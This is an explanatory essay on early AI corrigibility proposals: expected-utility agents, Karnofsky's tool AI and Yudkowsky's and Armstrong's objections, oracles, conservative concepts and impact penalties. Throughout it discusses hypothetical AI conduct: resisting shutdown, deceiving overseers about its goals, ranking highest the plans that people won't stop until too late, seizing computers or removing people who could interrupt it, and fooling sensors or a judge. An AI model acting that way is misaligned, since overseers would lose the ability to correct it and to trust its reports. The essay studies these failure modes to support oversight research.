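# Early corrigibility proposals that assumed an AI's utility calculations could be inspected

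## What an expected-utility agent calculates and what inspecting it would mean

AI safety researchers have tried to design corrigibility into advanced AI systems. A corrigible system does not resist when its overseers try to correct it or shut it down, and it may help them. The overseer, also called the user, operator or programmer, is the person or team entitled to check, correct or stop the system. The term "corrigibility" dates from October 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a blog post, *New paper* (2014), announcing the work that introduced it.

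*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from the worry that an agent pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if somebody switches the agent off or changes its goal, so by default the agent has a reason to prevent both. Under the paper's definition, a corrigible agent at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other agents. An article also titled *Corrigibility*, on the AI alignment website Arbital, adds that a corrigible agent does not try to obscure its thought processes from its operators. The article treats active help, such as rebuilding a broken shutdown button, as a stronger form of corrigibility that designers might not want.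 Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by paraphrasing the 2015 paper's list of requirements for an agent with a shutdown button.

Many of the early proposals concerned the Task AGI, an artificial general intelligence that carries out limited jobs for a user. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts it with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a Sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term aims in the world on its own. One attraction of the Task AGI was that it could ask its user questions before and during a job, provided that it recognized when a situation was ambiguous.

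Most of this work assumed that an AI would be a program that predicts the outcomes of its possible actions, scores them and takes the action with the best score. If an advanced AI worked like that, a person might be able to read its predictions and scores before it acted.

### The calculation

Expected utility is an average. For each action open to it, the agent considers the outcomes that might follow and gives each a probability. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability:

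EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes a, U(o) is the utility of o, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Arbital's *Expected utility agent* gives the example of an action with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 20, a 25% chance of one worth 35 and a 25% chance of one worth 45. The sum is 10 + 8.75 + 11.25, or 30. An expected-utility maximizer calculates this sum for every action and takes the action with the highest total.

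Soares and colleagues use a slightly longer version of the same rule. Their agent acts, observes something and acts again. It scores each first action by assuming that it will later choose the best second one, so the score depends partly on the agent's prediction of its own later behavior.

Suppose an overseer tells an agent to paint one car pink, and the agent's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The task and utility function come from Arbital's *Mild optimization*, but the three plans below and their probabilities are invented for this example. With this utility function, the expected utility of each plan is its probability of success.

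| Plan | Predicted outcome if it works | Utility of that outcome | Chance of success | Expected utility | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the car | One pink car, and the agent stops | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Paint the car and guard it | One pink car, with the agent keeping people away | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 2 |
| Build self-replicating painting machines | Pink cars everywhere, and machines still multiplying | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 1 |

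The maximizer takes the third plan because its expected utility is 0.0049 higher than that of guarding the car, and the utility function includes no penalty for the machines. The extra pink cars add no utility themselves, but they are backups in case the first car gets scratched or repainted, or was never properly pink.

Even an agent with a goal as modest as making the car pink would keep working after the car looked pink. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* explains why, using the enchanted broomstick from Disney's *Fantasia*, which has orders to fill a cauldron. When the cauldron looks full, the broomstick's cameras might still be faulty, or its memory wrong, so adding another bucket makes success a little more probable. Since the probability never quite reaches 1, some more laborious plan always has slightly higher expected utility, and the broomstick keeps adding water until the workshop floods.

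### What an overseer could read

If the program keeps this calculation in a form people can read, the overseer can inspect everything in the table, including the options, predicted outcomes, probabilities, utilities and ranking. Only the predicted outcomes show the danger. Someone who saw only the scores would think all three plans were good and the third the most reliable, and would probably approve the third. Seeing the utilities wouldn't help either, because the function gives the same 1 to a single painted car and to a world filling up with machines.

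An alarm set on the size of the scores would not catch it. As Soares and colleagues note, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The three plans could equally have scores of 98, 99.5 and 99.99, or scores in the millions.

An average also doesn't show how much the possible outcomes vary. *Expected Utility Maximization*, an introductory article on the theory, compares saving one person for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble scores 10 and the certain rescue scores 1. A plan certain to save ten people would also score 10, so an overseer who read only the score could not distinguish it from the gamble, which has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

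So the overseer needs the predictions, expressed in terms that a person recognizes, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that they will be. To score the three plans, the agent only has to be able to tell from each predicted future whether a car is pink. It could represent everything else, including machines, as unlabeled numbers and still make the same choice.

Researchers at the time knew this was unsolved. In *MIRI's Approach*, a post from its 2015 fundraiser, MIRI divided an agent's work into modeling the world, predicting what various plans would do, and ranking the results. It imagined a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal was to make as much diamond as possible. The program would have to find the carbon atoms bonded to four others in each predicted future. Nobody knew how to build a model of the world that a program could search in that way, even with unlimited computing power.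 The methods people understood treated each hypothesis about the world as a black box that output predicted sensor readings. A human inspecting the model would need even more than a program searching it.

According to a footnote in the same post, the three steps would overlap in practice. A real planner would use its ranking to decide which plans to predict in detail, to avoid wasting effort on obviously poor ones. Its overseer would therefore see an incomplete table, with detailed forecasts for the leading plans and rough forecasts or none for the rest.

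### Why the formalism appealed

A small group of researchers wrote about such agents. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at MIRI, which had three people on its research team in the summer of 2015, and their co-author Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They drew on Bostrom and on Steve Omohundro, who had argued that agents with very different goals would all tend to protect those goals. They took their model of a rational agent from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work.

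The researchers had no advanced AI to study, but expected utility let them reason about one without knowing how anyone would build it. MIRI chose its problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Its precedent was chess, where Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a program could play perfectly given enough computing power. It took another 46 years for a machine, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion. Deep Blue did not run Shannon's procedure, but MIRI thought the theory had to come first.

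Some also argued that advanced agents would fit the formalism whatever their design. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) begins with the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person will pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then trade the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, ending with the original slice and a penny less. Related theorems extend the point to choices under uncertainty, where an agent that avoids every self-defeating pattern of this kind behaves as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the text of a 2016 talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky justified describing advanced future agents by utility functions on these grounds. Critics dispute the inference, and one post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *there are no coherence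 theorems*, denies that such theorems exist.

Even if the argument succeeds, it is about behavior. That matters a great deal for anyone who hopes to read the calculation.

### Explicit utility functions, fitted ones and learned goals

An explicit utility function is a scoring rule that is a distinct part of a program and that the program uses to choose its actions. The pink-car agent has one. A fitted utility function is a scoring rule that an observer infers from an agent's choices, whether or not the agent computes anything like it.

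The 2017 Arbital article gives a good example of the second, a hospital administrator named Robert who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as he can. An observer can work out a price per life that accounts for what he funded. Robert may never have thought of a price, and might find the idea repugnant. If he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000 and meets no case in between, $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. Inspecting Robert's brain might not show which is right, because it may never have contained a price.

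It can also be too easy to fit a utility function to an agent's behavior. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximizes a function that returns 1 whenever it does what it in fact does. A comment beneath Arbital's article on expected-utility agents warns against concluding that an agent "is" a maximizer because it "can be viewed as" one, since the agent need not represent the function anywhere. Even fitted utilities that predict new choices may not guide an agent's other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven language models and predicted 94% of further choices, but offering the models outcomes that they ranked highly did not improve their work.

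An overseer who wants to read an agent's scores needs the agent to use an explicit utility function, but the coherence argument implies only that one can be fitted to its behavior. MIRI had a reason to expect something closer to an explicit function. It argued in its 2015 post that a system that does nothing like modeling, predicting and ranking will have a hard time steering the future. But something like ranking could be spread through a program in a form that no one would recognize as a list of scores.

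A learned goal is whatever a trained system has come to pursue. It is stored in the system's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no programmer wrote it. It might take the form of a scoring rule. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers neural networks that themselves search for good options, and calls the objective such a network actually uses its mesa-objective. The paper distinguishes this from the behavioral objective, which a perfect observer would infer from what the network does. A learned goal might also be a collection of habits with no score. A network that training rewarded for pink cars might have come to pursue pink cars or pink surfaces in general, and it might behave the same way in either case until it encountered a pink wall. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks contain anything like an expected-utility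 calculation.

### Four requirements

A safety proposal may need up to four different things from a utility calculation, and the pink car illustrates each.

- The goal is written. A programmer typed in "1 if at least one car is pink, 0 otherwise" and can find that line again.
- The score is computed. The program really works out 0.98, 0.995 and 0.9999 and takes the largest, where Robert may only act as though he had a price in mind.
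- The calculation is readable. The overseer opens the entry for the third plan and finds self-replicating machines there, in terms that a person understands.
- What the overseer reads is faithful. The entry on the screen is the one that drives the action; a program that displays the first plan and carries out the third fails here.

Either of the first two requirements can be met without the other. A network with a mesa-objective would compute a score that nobody wrote. Programmers can also write down a goal and use it only to grade a system during training, which doesn't ensure that the finished system computes it. Some definitions of corrigibility include the first requirement. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) defines it in terms of authorized people altering goals and constraints that somebody "encoded in the agent when it was first started".

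Whether the text an overseer reads is faithful to the agent's calculation depends on how the text is produced. A printout of the numbers that the program is about to use is faithful almost by construction. A description that the agent writes for its overseer is much less reliable, because the agent chooses what to write as it chooses any other action, by expected utility. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that maximizes one utility function, and learns that its programmers intended another, has an incentive to make them believe the two are the same. An overseer who relies on such a description therefore needs the agent to be partly corrigible already.

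## Showing a person the ranked plans before anything is done

The simplest way to let an overseer read an AI's calculation is to build a program that finishes the calculation, displays it and stops. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky argued for building advanced AI this way, an approach he called "tool AI". Karnofsky was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which people had repeatedly asked to assess the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). He advised against donating to the institute, partly because it seemed to assume that any advanced AI would be an agent that maximized a utility function.

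### Calculation without execution

Karnofsky contrasts a tool with an agent. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the data they have. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for its user, including the best action, its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well.

His main example was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. Users who dislike the route can change the settings and look at another. He granted that an observer could fit a utility function to Google Maps, as to anything else. But the program isn't trying to maximize anything by getting people to drive a certain way, so it has no reason to trick them.

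Karnofsky thought this would work for software generally. Wherever scoring is a separate step in the code, programmers can replace the instructions that execute the winning action with instructions that display it. IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily list its candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that any intelligent system has to consider possible actions and score them before it executes one. If so, programmers could always stop it after scoring and have it display the results.

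A tool version of the pink-car program would show its user the plan to build self-replicating machines, along with the forecast that the machines would multiply everywhere. The user could rule out that plan and run the program again.

A large part of the appeal was that nobody would need to get the goal right on the first attempt. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone launched an agent to maximize a supposedly safe utility function, even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the argument for it. He argued that complex plans usually fail when people can't learn from trying them out. With a tool, people could see which plans scored highest under a utility function before they gave it to an agent.

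He also answered some objections in advance. A tool that needed more data could display a recommendation to collect it and explain why. If developers used a tool to improve its own code, they could stop after a set number of rounds, and the result would be another tool. He conceded that some kinds of AI, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind, might have no tool mode. But he thought that the institute's approach, which required people to design a utility function, wouldn't work for most of those either.

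### The program line by line

Karnofsky had sketched such a program the year before, in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) refer to it as GMAGI, for "Google Maps AGI". Yudkowsky reproduced the code in his response, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). In outline, it runs:

```
scoring_rule = interpret(user_request)
for each action in possible_actions:
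    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = scoring_rule(outcome)
    if score is the highest so far: best = action
show(best)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a utility function. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand requests about as well as a person does. The loop then predicts the outcome of each action on a fixed list, using a fixed set of data too large for any human to process. He pictured the prediction function as the human method of making predictions, running on better hardware. He thought only this function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

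The program scores each action's outcome and stores the action if that score is the highest so far. Its last line opens a display, like the one in Google Maps, that breaks the highest-scoring action into parts and shows what would happen at different times and under different conditions.

As written, the loop keeps only the highest-scoring action, so the user of a pink-car tool would see only the plan involving self-replicating machines. In Karnofsky's 2012 description, the tool also shows other high-scoring actions. Adding this would take only a few more lines of code.

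Of the four requirements, the proposal depends most on the calculation being readable and the display showing it accurately. The program also has to compute a score to rank the plans. It doesn't need a goal written in advance by a programmer, since it builds one from each request and the user can correct a bad one. Karnofsky expected the display to be accurate because its code would follow a fixed procedure that doesn't maximize anything.

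Tallinn was more worried about the prediction function. He asked what would keep it harmless when a user posed a very hard question, such as whether a given program would ever halt. A system powerful enough to be useful might try to take over more computers to work out the answer. Karnofsky replied that considering an action means estimating its consequences without performing it, and that people do this safely all the time.

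Tallinn also pointed out that someone could easily turn the tool into an agent. A short "master" program could repeatedly query the tool about which data to send over the internet in order to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then send that data. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be trivial. He also agreed that a greedy or malicious user could do enormous harm with the tool even without the loop, so his claim that it would be safe applied only to users with good intentions.

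### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky called four parts of this program "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work. They were the understanding of what the user wants, the model of the world, the planner, and the function that explains the plan to the user. He expected a safe tool to require much the same research and nearly the same team as a safe agent, because the two would be similar inside.

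The code has no real planner, because a loop over all possible actions would never finish. Google Maps doesn't check every route either. Yudkowsky compared the problem to Rubik's Cube, where a program can calculate exactly what any sequence of moves will do without finding the shortest solution. On harder problems a planner would at best return a good plan, and that plan would depend on what was easy for the search to find as well as on the utility function. An overseer reading the ranked list would not see a safer plan that the search had missed.

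The explanation might also be too big to read. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, ending in positions that the program has rated by a formula. Or the tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and nobody could work out for themselves whether the protein would fold into the predicted shape. Making the protein in a laboratory and testing it would be a good check, but testing isn't much help with a plan that people can only try once.

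Users might respond by requiring plans they can understand. Yudkowsky thought this would cause new problems, and gave an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. Someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there isn't one and that the patient will soon die, with 99.999% certainty. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

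According to a comment on the LessWrong post *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, the program would count this as a success because it was searching for an answer that was technically correct and took little computation to find. Giving this answer made it correct, and the suicide had no effect on the program's score.

If the program scores its answers by how good the outcome is, it may give a false answer that leads to a good outcome. If it scores them by how happy the patient ends up, it may persuade the patient to take drugs.

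Another comment on the same post objects that the example describes an agent, not a tool. A tool would tend to choose its answer separately from how it presents that answer, so it would not pick wording for its effect on the patient. That seems a fair defense of Karnofsky's code, in which nothing scores the display. But somebody then has to write a fixed procedure that can describe any plan well.

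Armstrong thought this was nearly the whole problem. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he imagined asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. The user might hope for a short list that included "kill all humans" and "cure all diseases", and pick the cure. A more likely list would start with many ways of killing everyone, by plague, nuclear weapons or nanobots, and might not include the good plans. Armstrong thought even this list would be useful, because the user could adjust the request and try again.

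A real plan would be a long, unlabeled series of instructions to fund a certain laboratory, email a certain politician or type certain commands. The user would depend on the tool's summary to know what they added up to. If the tool chose its summaries by some standard, such as whether people in the future would agree that the summary was good, that standard would be another utility function, and a mistake in it could be just as dangerous. One way to score well would be to kill everyone and summarize the plan as a cure. People couldn't pick the best of several summaries either, since they wouldn't know which plan each one described. Armstrong suggested training the tool on toy problems and spot-checking its summaries, but he didn't consider either a strong safeguard.

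### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky in the comments with a more exact proposal based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. No real computer could run AIXI in full, so Karnofsky assumed that someone had found an efficient approximation. His program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. Fixed procedures with no utility function would do the printing and answering, and the program would contain no code for carrying out the policy.

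People would examine the policy. If it looked destructive, they would adjust the utility function and run the program again. Once the policy looked safe, they would carry it out by other means. They would automate more of the process only after the program had reliably produced safe policies.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not produce such a printout. It combines an enormous number of black-box hypotheses, of the kind MIRI's 2015 post described, and its plans are only motor commands. He thought some other design might have readable thoughts but would be hard to build.

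Even with a readable model of the world, the program would have to select which effects to report based on what people care about, because every action has too many effects to list in full. Yudkowsky imagined a plan to free up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. If the program has no information that people value music, its report might omit the loss. So the program would need to contain some of the knowledge of human values that Karnofsky had hoped people could supply as they read.

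Karnofsky thought software developers solved such problems all the time. He gave the example of Google Maps, which doesn't work the way he thinks. He would learn little from a dump of its calculations, but its route map shows him what he needs to know. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted anyone could easily find out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed its developers had good interfaces for finding this out. Neither offered evidence about what those developers could see.

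Yudkowsky hoped to keep parts of his own future AI system understandable to its programmers, but he expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty and thought his plans might fail because of it.

### Oracle AI

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a tool was a kind of Oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and assesses ways to control it. Yudkowsky called tool AI a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". Karnofsky thought the paper assumed an agent with its own utility function, trapped in a box by humans trying to contain it. He had also heard people describe an Oracle whose utility function made it want to answer helpfully, but he thought this function would be about as hard to design as a safe agent's. A tool, as he defined it, had no such function.

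If Karnofsky was right about this, overseers would have to ask whether an Oracle with a utility function was trying to manipulate them, but with a tool they would worry instead that the scoring was wrong or the description left something out. One commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar distinction, arguing that a tool only tries to report which plans would maximize its parameter and does not try to maximize it.

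Armstrong suggests that the difference could disappear in practice. His example is a plan to kill everyone one at a time, starting with Abdul and then Beatrice. An agent could carry it out, but people following a tool's instructions would become suspicious after a murder or two and stop. If the tool predicts this, it gives the plan a low score. The plans with high scores will be ones that nobody wants to stop, at least until it is too late. A tool that accurately predicts what its users will do can therefore favor seductive plans without any desire to seduce.

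Armstrong concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than an agent, and thought Oracles were a more sensible approach to study. One later design, the counterfactual Oracle, is meant to deal with manipulation by choosing each answer as if nobody would read it.

### How tools become agents

By 2016 Karnofsky was less confident about tools. He explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he had learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Reinforcement learning seemed to make effective agents easier to build than effective tools, and both methods made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its results. He had recognized these possibilities before but thought them unlikely.

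He had also expected AI researchers to have something like the tool-agent distinction in mind when they dismissed the institute's worries. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention in 2014, he did not see any of them use the distinction. He still thought tools had some potential, but saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen went further that year in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents would beat tools in the market. Waiting for a person slows a tool down. If a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's decision time, the program can never run more than twice as fast, however much its developers improve the rest. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, people at first added a lot to their program's play, but from around 2007 teams increasingly won because the humans on the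 other team had made mistakes, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. Most users would also rather have the result than the advice. For example, they would rather get to their destination without having to drive.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to work on a difficult case. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as strong as a professional, then became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also do whatever a tool can by only answering questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well.

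Gwern thought even Google Maps might not be a tool. Drivers follow its directions and change the traffic, and their phones send data on the new traffic back to Google. He assumed that Google also experiments constantly on users to get them to use the service more. He called Google Maps a "secret agent" with a hidden reward function. If he is right, a display meant only to inform its users can also influence them.

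A tool AI might also recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) considers a user who asks for the best plan their resources allow. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better than anyone else at carrying out plans, so the best plan is likely to have the AI act. The user could refuse, but the tool's ranking would show how much they were giving up.

Bostrom was concerned about what a tool might do before it displayed anything. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, he suggested that a powerful program might plan its search for a solution, and that the plan might begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. If tools were going to behave like agents anyway, he thought it better to build an agent from the start, because programmers could more easily see what criteria would determine its output.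 This nearly reversed Karnofsky's argument by treating the agent as the more readable design.

In April 2023 a post titled *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* asked how the two sides' forecasts had turned out. At the time, most people used language models to answer questions and draft text, much as Karnofsky had imagined using a tool. By late 2026 Gwern's economic prediction looks right. The leading companies' models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives much the same explanation as Gwern did, that building agents makes business sense because users want them.

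His prediction about intelligence is harder to judge. Language models acquire much of their knowledge by learning to predict a huge, fixed collection of text, which is close to the kind of training he expected to fall behind. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning and long tasks, as his argument would suggest. Gwern also points out that GPT-3, an early language model that OpenAI trained only to predict text, could already imitate agents well. Training a system only to predict did not guarantee that it would behave like a tool.

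Developers turn language models into agents with a program much like Tallinn's master program. The program gives the model a task, carries out the step the model proposes, such as running a command, and returns the result so that the model can propose another. Connecting language models in this way has proved both easy and tempting, although Karnofsky told Tallinn in 2011 that hooking up a car to Google Maps like this was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

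Some of these agents still stop and ask a person to approve a step. The person sees the proposed command, and perhaps some of the model's written reasoning, but not a ranked list of alternatives with a predicted outcome and a score for each.

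## Conservative agents that flag unfamiliar steps

An overseer who must read every plan in full will soon have too much to read. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested that a Task AGI could stay close to what people had already approved and ask its user only about whatever was new. He called this conservatism. A conservative concept defines success narrowly, and conservative planning means preferring familiar ways to achieve it.

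### Narrow concepts

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces the idea with a guessing game. Someone thinks of a category of numbers and tells the learner that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules fit these answers.

| Rule | Numbers that fit it | Simple? | Conservative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and 9^999 | Yes | No |
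| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | Slightly less | More so |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | No | Completely |

By default, a learning program would choose the simplest rule, all odd numbers, and would then accept 9^999, which has little in common with 3 or 19 besides being odd. A conservative concept is a simple rule that includes as few things as possible. It has to be simple because a list of the examples would exclude anything new.

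How simple a rule is depends on the vocabulary the learner uses to write it. Emma Borhanian, commenting on Yudkowsky's page, doubted that the rule about primes was simpler than the list. She thought the definition of a prime would be worth including only if there were more numbers to explain.

The burrito problem applies the idea to a physical task. A Task AGI sees five burritos and five other things, and must then make a burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the ten contained poison, the simplest rule that separates burritos from other things won't refer to poison. The trainers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might still use ricin, and after a ricin example it might use radioactive iodine. A conservative rule would exclude all three because none of the good burritos contained anything like them. The trainers would need good examples, but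 they wouldn't need to foresee every way a burrito can kill someone. The rule must still allow a sixth burrito whose exact molecules differ from those of the first five.

Taylor et al. (2016), in MIRI's research agenda on machine learning, asked whether existing methods could learn such concepts. They imagined a system with scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If the system makes whatever its classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver, it may produce a minuscule one, or a strange object that the classifier mistakes for one. Adding such objects to the training data helps only partly, because people struggle to label them and the retrained classifier makes new errors. Another method trains a second network to distinguish the system's products from real screwdrivers, but that network may detect differences the system can't remove, such as a shade of paint the system can't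 get.

Taylor et al. suggested reducing each object to its important features and adding anomaly detection, which picks out things unlike the training examples. They weren't sure this would work, or that conservative concepts formed a natural category.

### Why the boundary surrounds causes

A poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical on camera. If the AI draws its boundary around images, the boundary will include both, however narrow it is. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the boundary around whatever caused the images. The AI has no direct access to those causes, so it has to draw the boundary around objects in its own model of the world.

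In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a real failure of this kind, which he had heard about from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. A robot learning to put a block in a slot placed the block so that it looked to the robot's cameras as if it was in the slot, when it was actually far away. Christiano thought Finn's team had fixed the problem by giving the robot data on its joint positions.

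Taylor et al. doubted that extra sensors would be enough for a highly capable AI, which might fool all of them at once. They sketched an alternative for an AI told to put a sandwich in a room. The AI would compare each predicted state of the world with one that certainly contained a sandwich, using features that help predict future observations. A printed picture of a sandwich would count as different from a sandwich, because moving the camera would reveal the paper.

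However, the AI could also connect itself to a virtual world in which the sandwich looked real from every angle, and no future observation would expose this. Taylor et al. suggested that the AI might have to consider the past as well, because just before entering the virtual world it could have looked at the table and found no sandwich.

A conservative concept of a burrito depends on a world model in which the AI can identify burritos. MIRI had said the year before that nobody knew how to build such a model for its diamond-making program.

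### Familiar plans and flagged steps

A conservative planner asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them. It would not build nanomachines to assemble one, because people don't usually make burritos that way. In Arbital's other example, an AI watches human players run around in a game, then has to plan how to move a box across a room. The AI could fly, but a conservative planner would stay on the ground, as the players did.

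Arbital describes two ways to use this preference. The AI can look for a plan with few or no unfamiliar steps and carry it out. Or it can make a plan of any kind, flag the unfamiliar steps and send them to the user before acting. Flagging is useful when every familiar plan is worse in some other respect, for example if a nanomachine could make the burrito with fewer side effects than any kitchen.

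Given the three plans for painting one car pink, an AI that avoided unfamiliar steps would probably just paint the car, although that plan has the lowest expected utility. An AI that flagged unfamiliar steps could still choose the self-replicating machines, but it would have to ask its user about the step that builds them. The user would only need to read about that step, not the rest of the plan or the ranking. This is much less work for the user than tool AI, and it directs attention to the dangerous part of the plan, which the user could not identify from the utility scores.

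Both versions need a measure of how similar one plan or step is to another, and it has to work on plans as the AI represents them. The level of detail also matters. A plan to build dangerous machines might consist of emails, purchases and deliveries, each much like thousands that people have approved, so an agent that compared them one at a time would flag none of them. But if the measure counted every difference, the agent would flag every step, including routine purchases, because no two are identical.

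Only one of the four requirements applies to an AI that avoids unfamiliar steps: it needs a computed score to compare plans before it acts. It can learn its goal from examples, and nobody has to read its plans if the similarity measure works. Flagging unfamiliar steps also requires steps that the user can understand and descriptions that match what the AI will do. Armstrong objected to tool AI that a real plan might be a long series of unlabeled instructions, and the same objection applies to a flagged step. Arbital concedes that flagging would have "the standard problems with user checking".

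Even a conservative agent that worked as designed might produce a bad result. Arbital gives the example of an AI trained to produce smiles. If it used the simplest concept of a smile, it might turn all the matter within reach into molecule-sized smiley faces. With a conservative concept and conservative planning, it might accept only smiles on living human heads experiencing pleasure, and so give people heroin. Arbital describes this outcome as significantly closer to the intended goal, and proposes conservatism as one safety measure among several.

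### Loopholes in "conservative"

A conservative AI still searches for the best plan among those that count as conservative. A powerful enough search may find a strange plan that satisfies the measure of conservatism but is still dangerous. Arbital warns that if people rely on conservatism to prevent disasters, it must have no such loopholes.

The article suggests a stricter definition that would also exclude an option if it was the only conservative one with some special property the AI was searching for. But anything the AI plans has the special property that the AI planned it, so a rule like this might exclude every plan.

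Commenters on the article compared a conservative concept to an ordinary classifier that avoids false positives. One wrote a formula that penalized false positives 100 times as heavily as false negatives, with a further penalty for complicated rules. This formula counts only mistakes on the labeled data. Someone in the same discussion noted that the data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. If no one thought to include a poisoned burrito in the data, for example, the formula would not penalize a classifier for accepting one.

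### Whether a good learner would be conservative anyway

Christiano doubted that conservatism needed separate research. He wanted to turn most of the problems on Yudkowsky's list into learning problems. For example, people would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid them.

For the burrito problem, Christiano (2016) proposed that the AI consider many possible meanings of "burrito", give each a probability, and make the thing most likely to be a burrito rather than the most burrito-like thing possible. Yudkowsky replied that this could still lead to extremes. If the good examples were fresh and the bad ones stale, the AI might remove every trace of staleness and then keep making the burrito fresher, unless it had considered the hypothesis that a burrito can be too fresh. It might also learn how people judge burritos and present them with a weird object whose appearance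 made them absolutely certain it was a burrito. He granted that considering enough hypotheses might amount to conservatism in practice.

In a second comment, Christiano (2016) supposed that developers had a judge, a process they could run to determine whether something was a burrito, and that they rewarded the AI according to its verdicts. If the AI could learn the concept "definitely a burrito", it would use it, because definite burritos would reliably earn a high reward. Conservatism would then come from ordinary learning. Without a judge, the AI would have to extend the concept to new cases in the way people intended, and Christiano felt hopeless about that.

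Yudkowsky asked whether the AI could seize control of the judge, and what would happen with poisons the judge's builders didn't know about. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. If it checked a random 1% of burritos, it could use 50 times as much computing power on each one as the maker did, and the total computing power used would rise by only half. But he didn't think developers could simply ask the judge for a verdict, and he said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that would let the judge win.

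They therefore disagreed mostly about whether anyone could build a good enough judge. If someone could, the AI would hardly need a special definition of "conservative".

### Penalties for large effects

Yudkowsky's list also included low impact. An AI that avoids all large effects, or checks them with its user, will avoid large bad ones, and he hoped that "big" would be easier to define than "bad". He warned that such an AI, if asked to paint cars, might freeze everything else in place or alter people's brains so that nobody noticed the new color.

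Taylor et al. discuss an early proposal by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, in which the AI predicts a few features of the world with and without its plan and receives a penalty for the difference. Such an AI might build someone a house and then stop them from moving in, because living there would change their career and the local economy.

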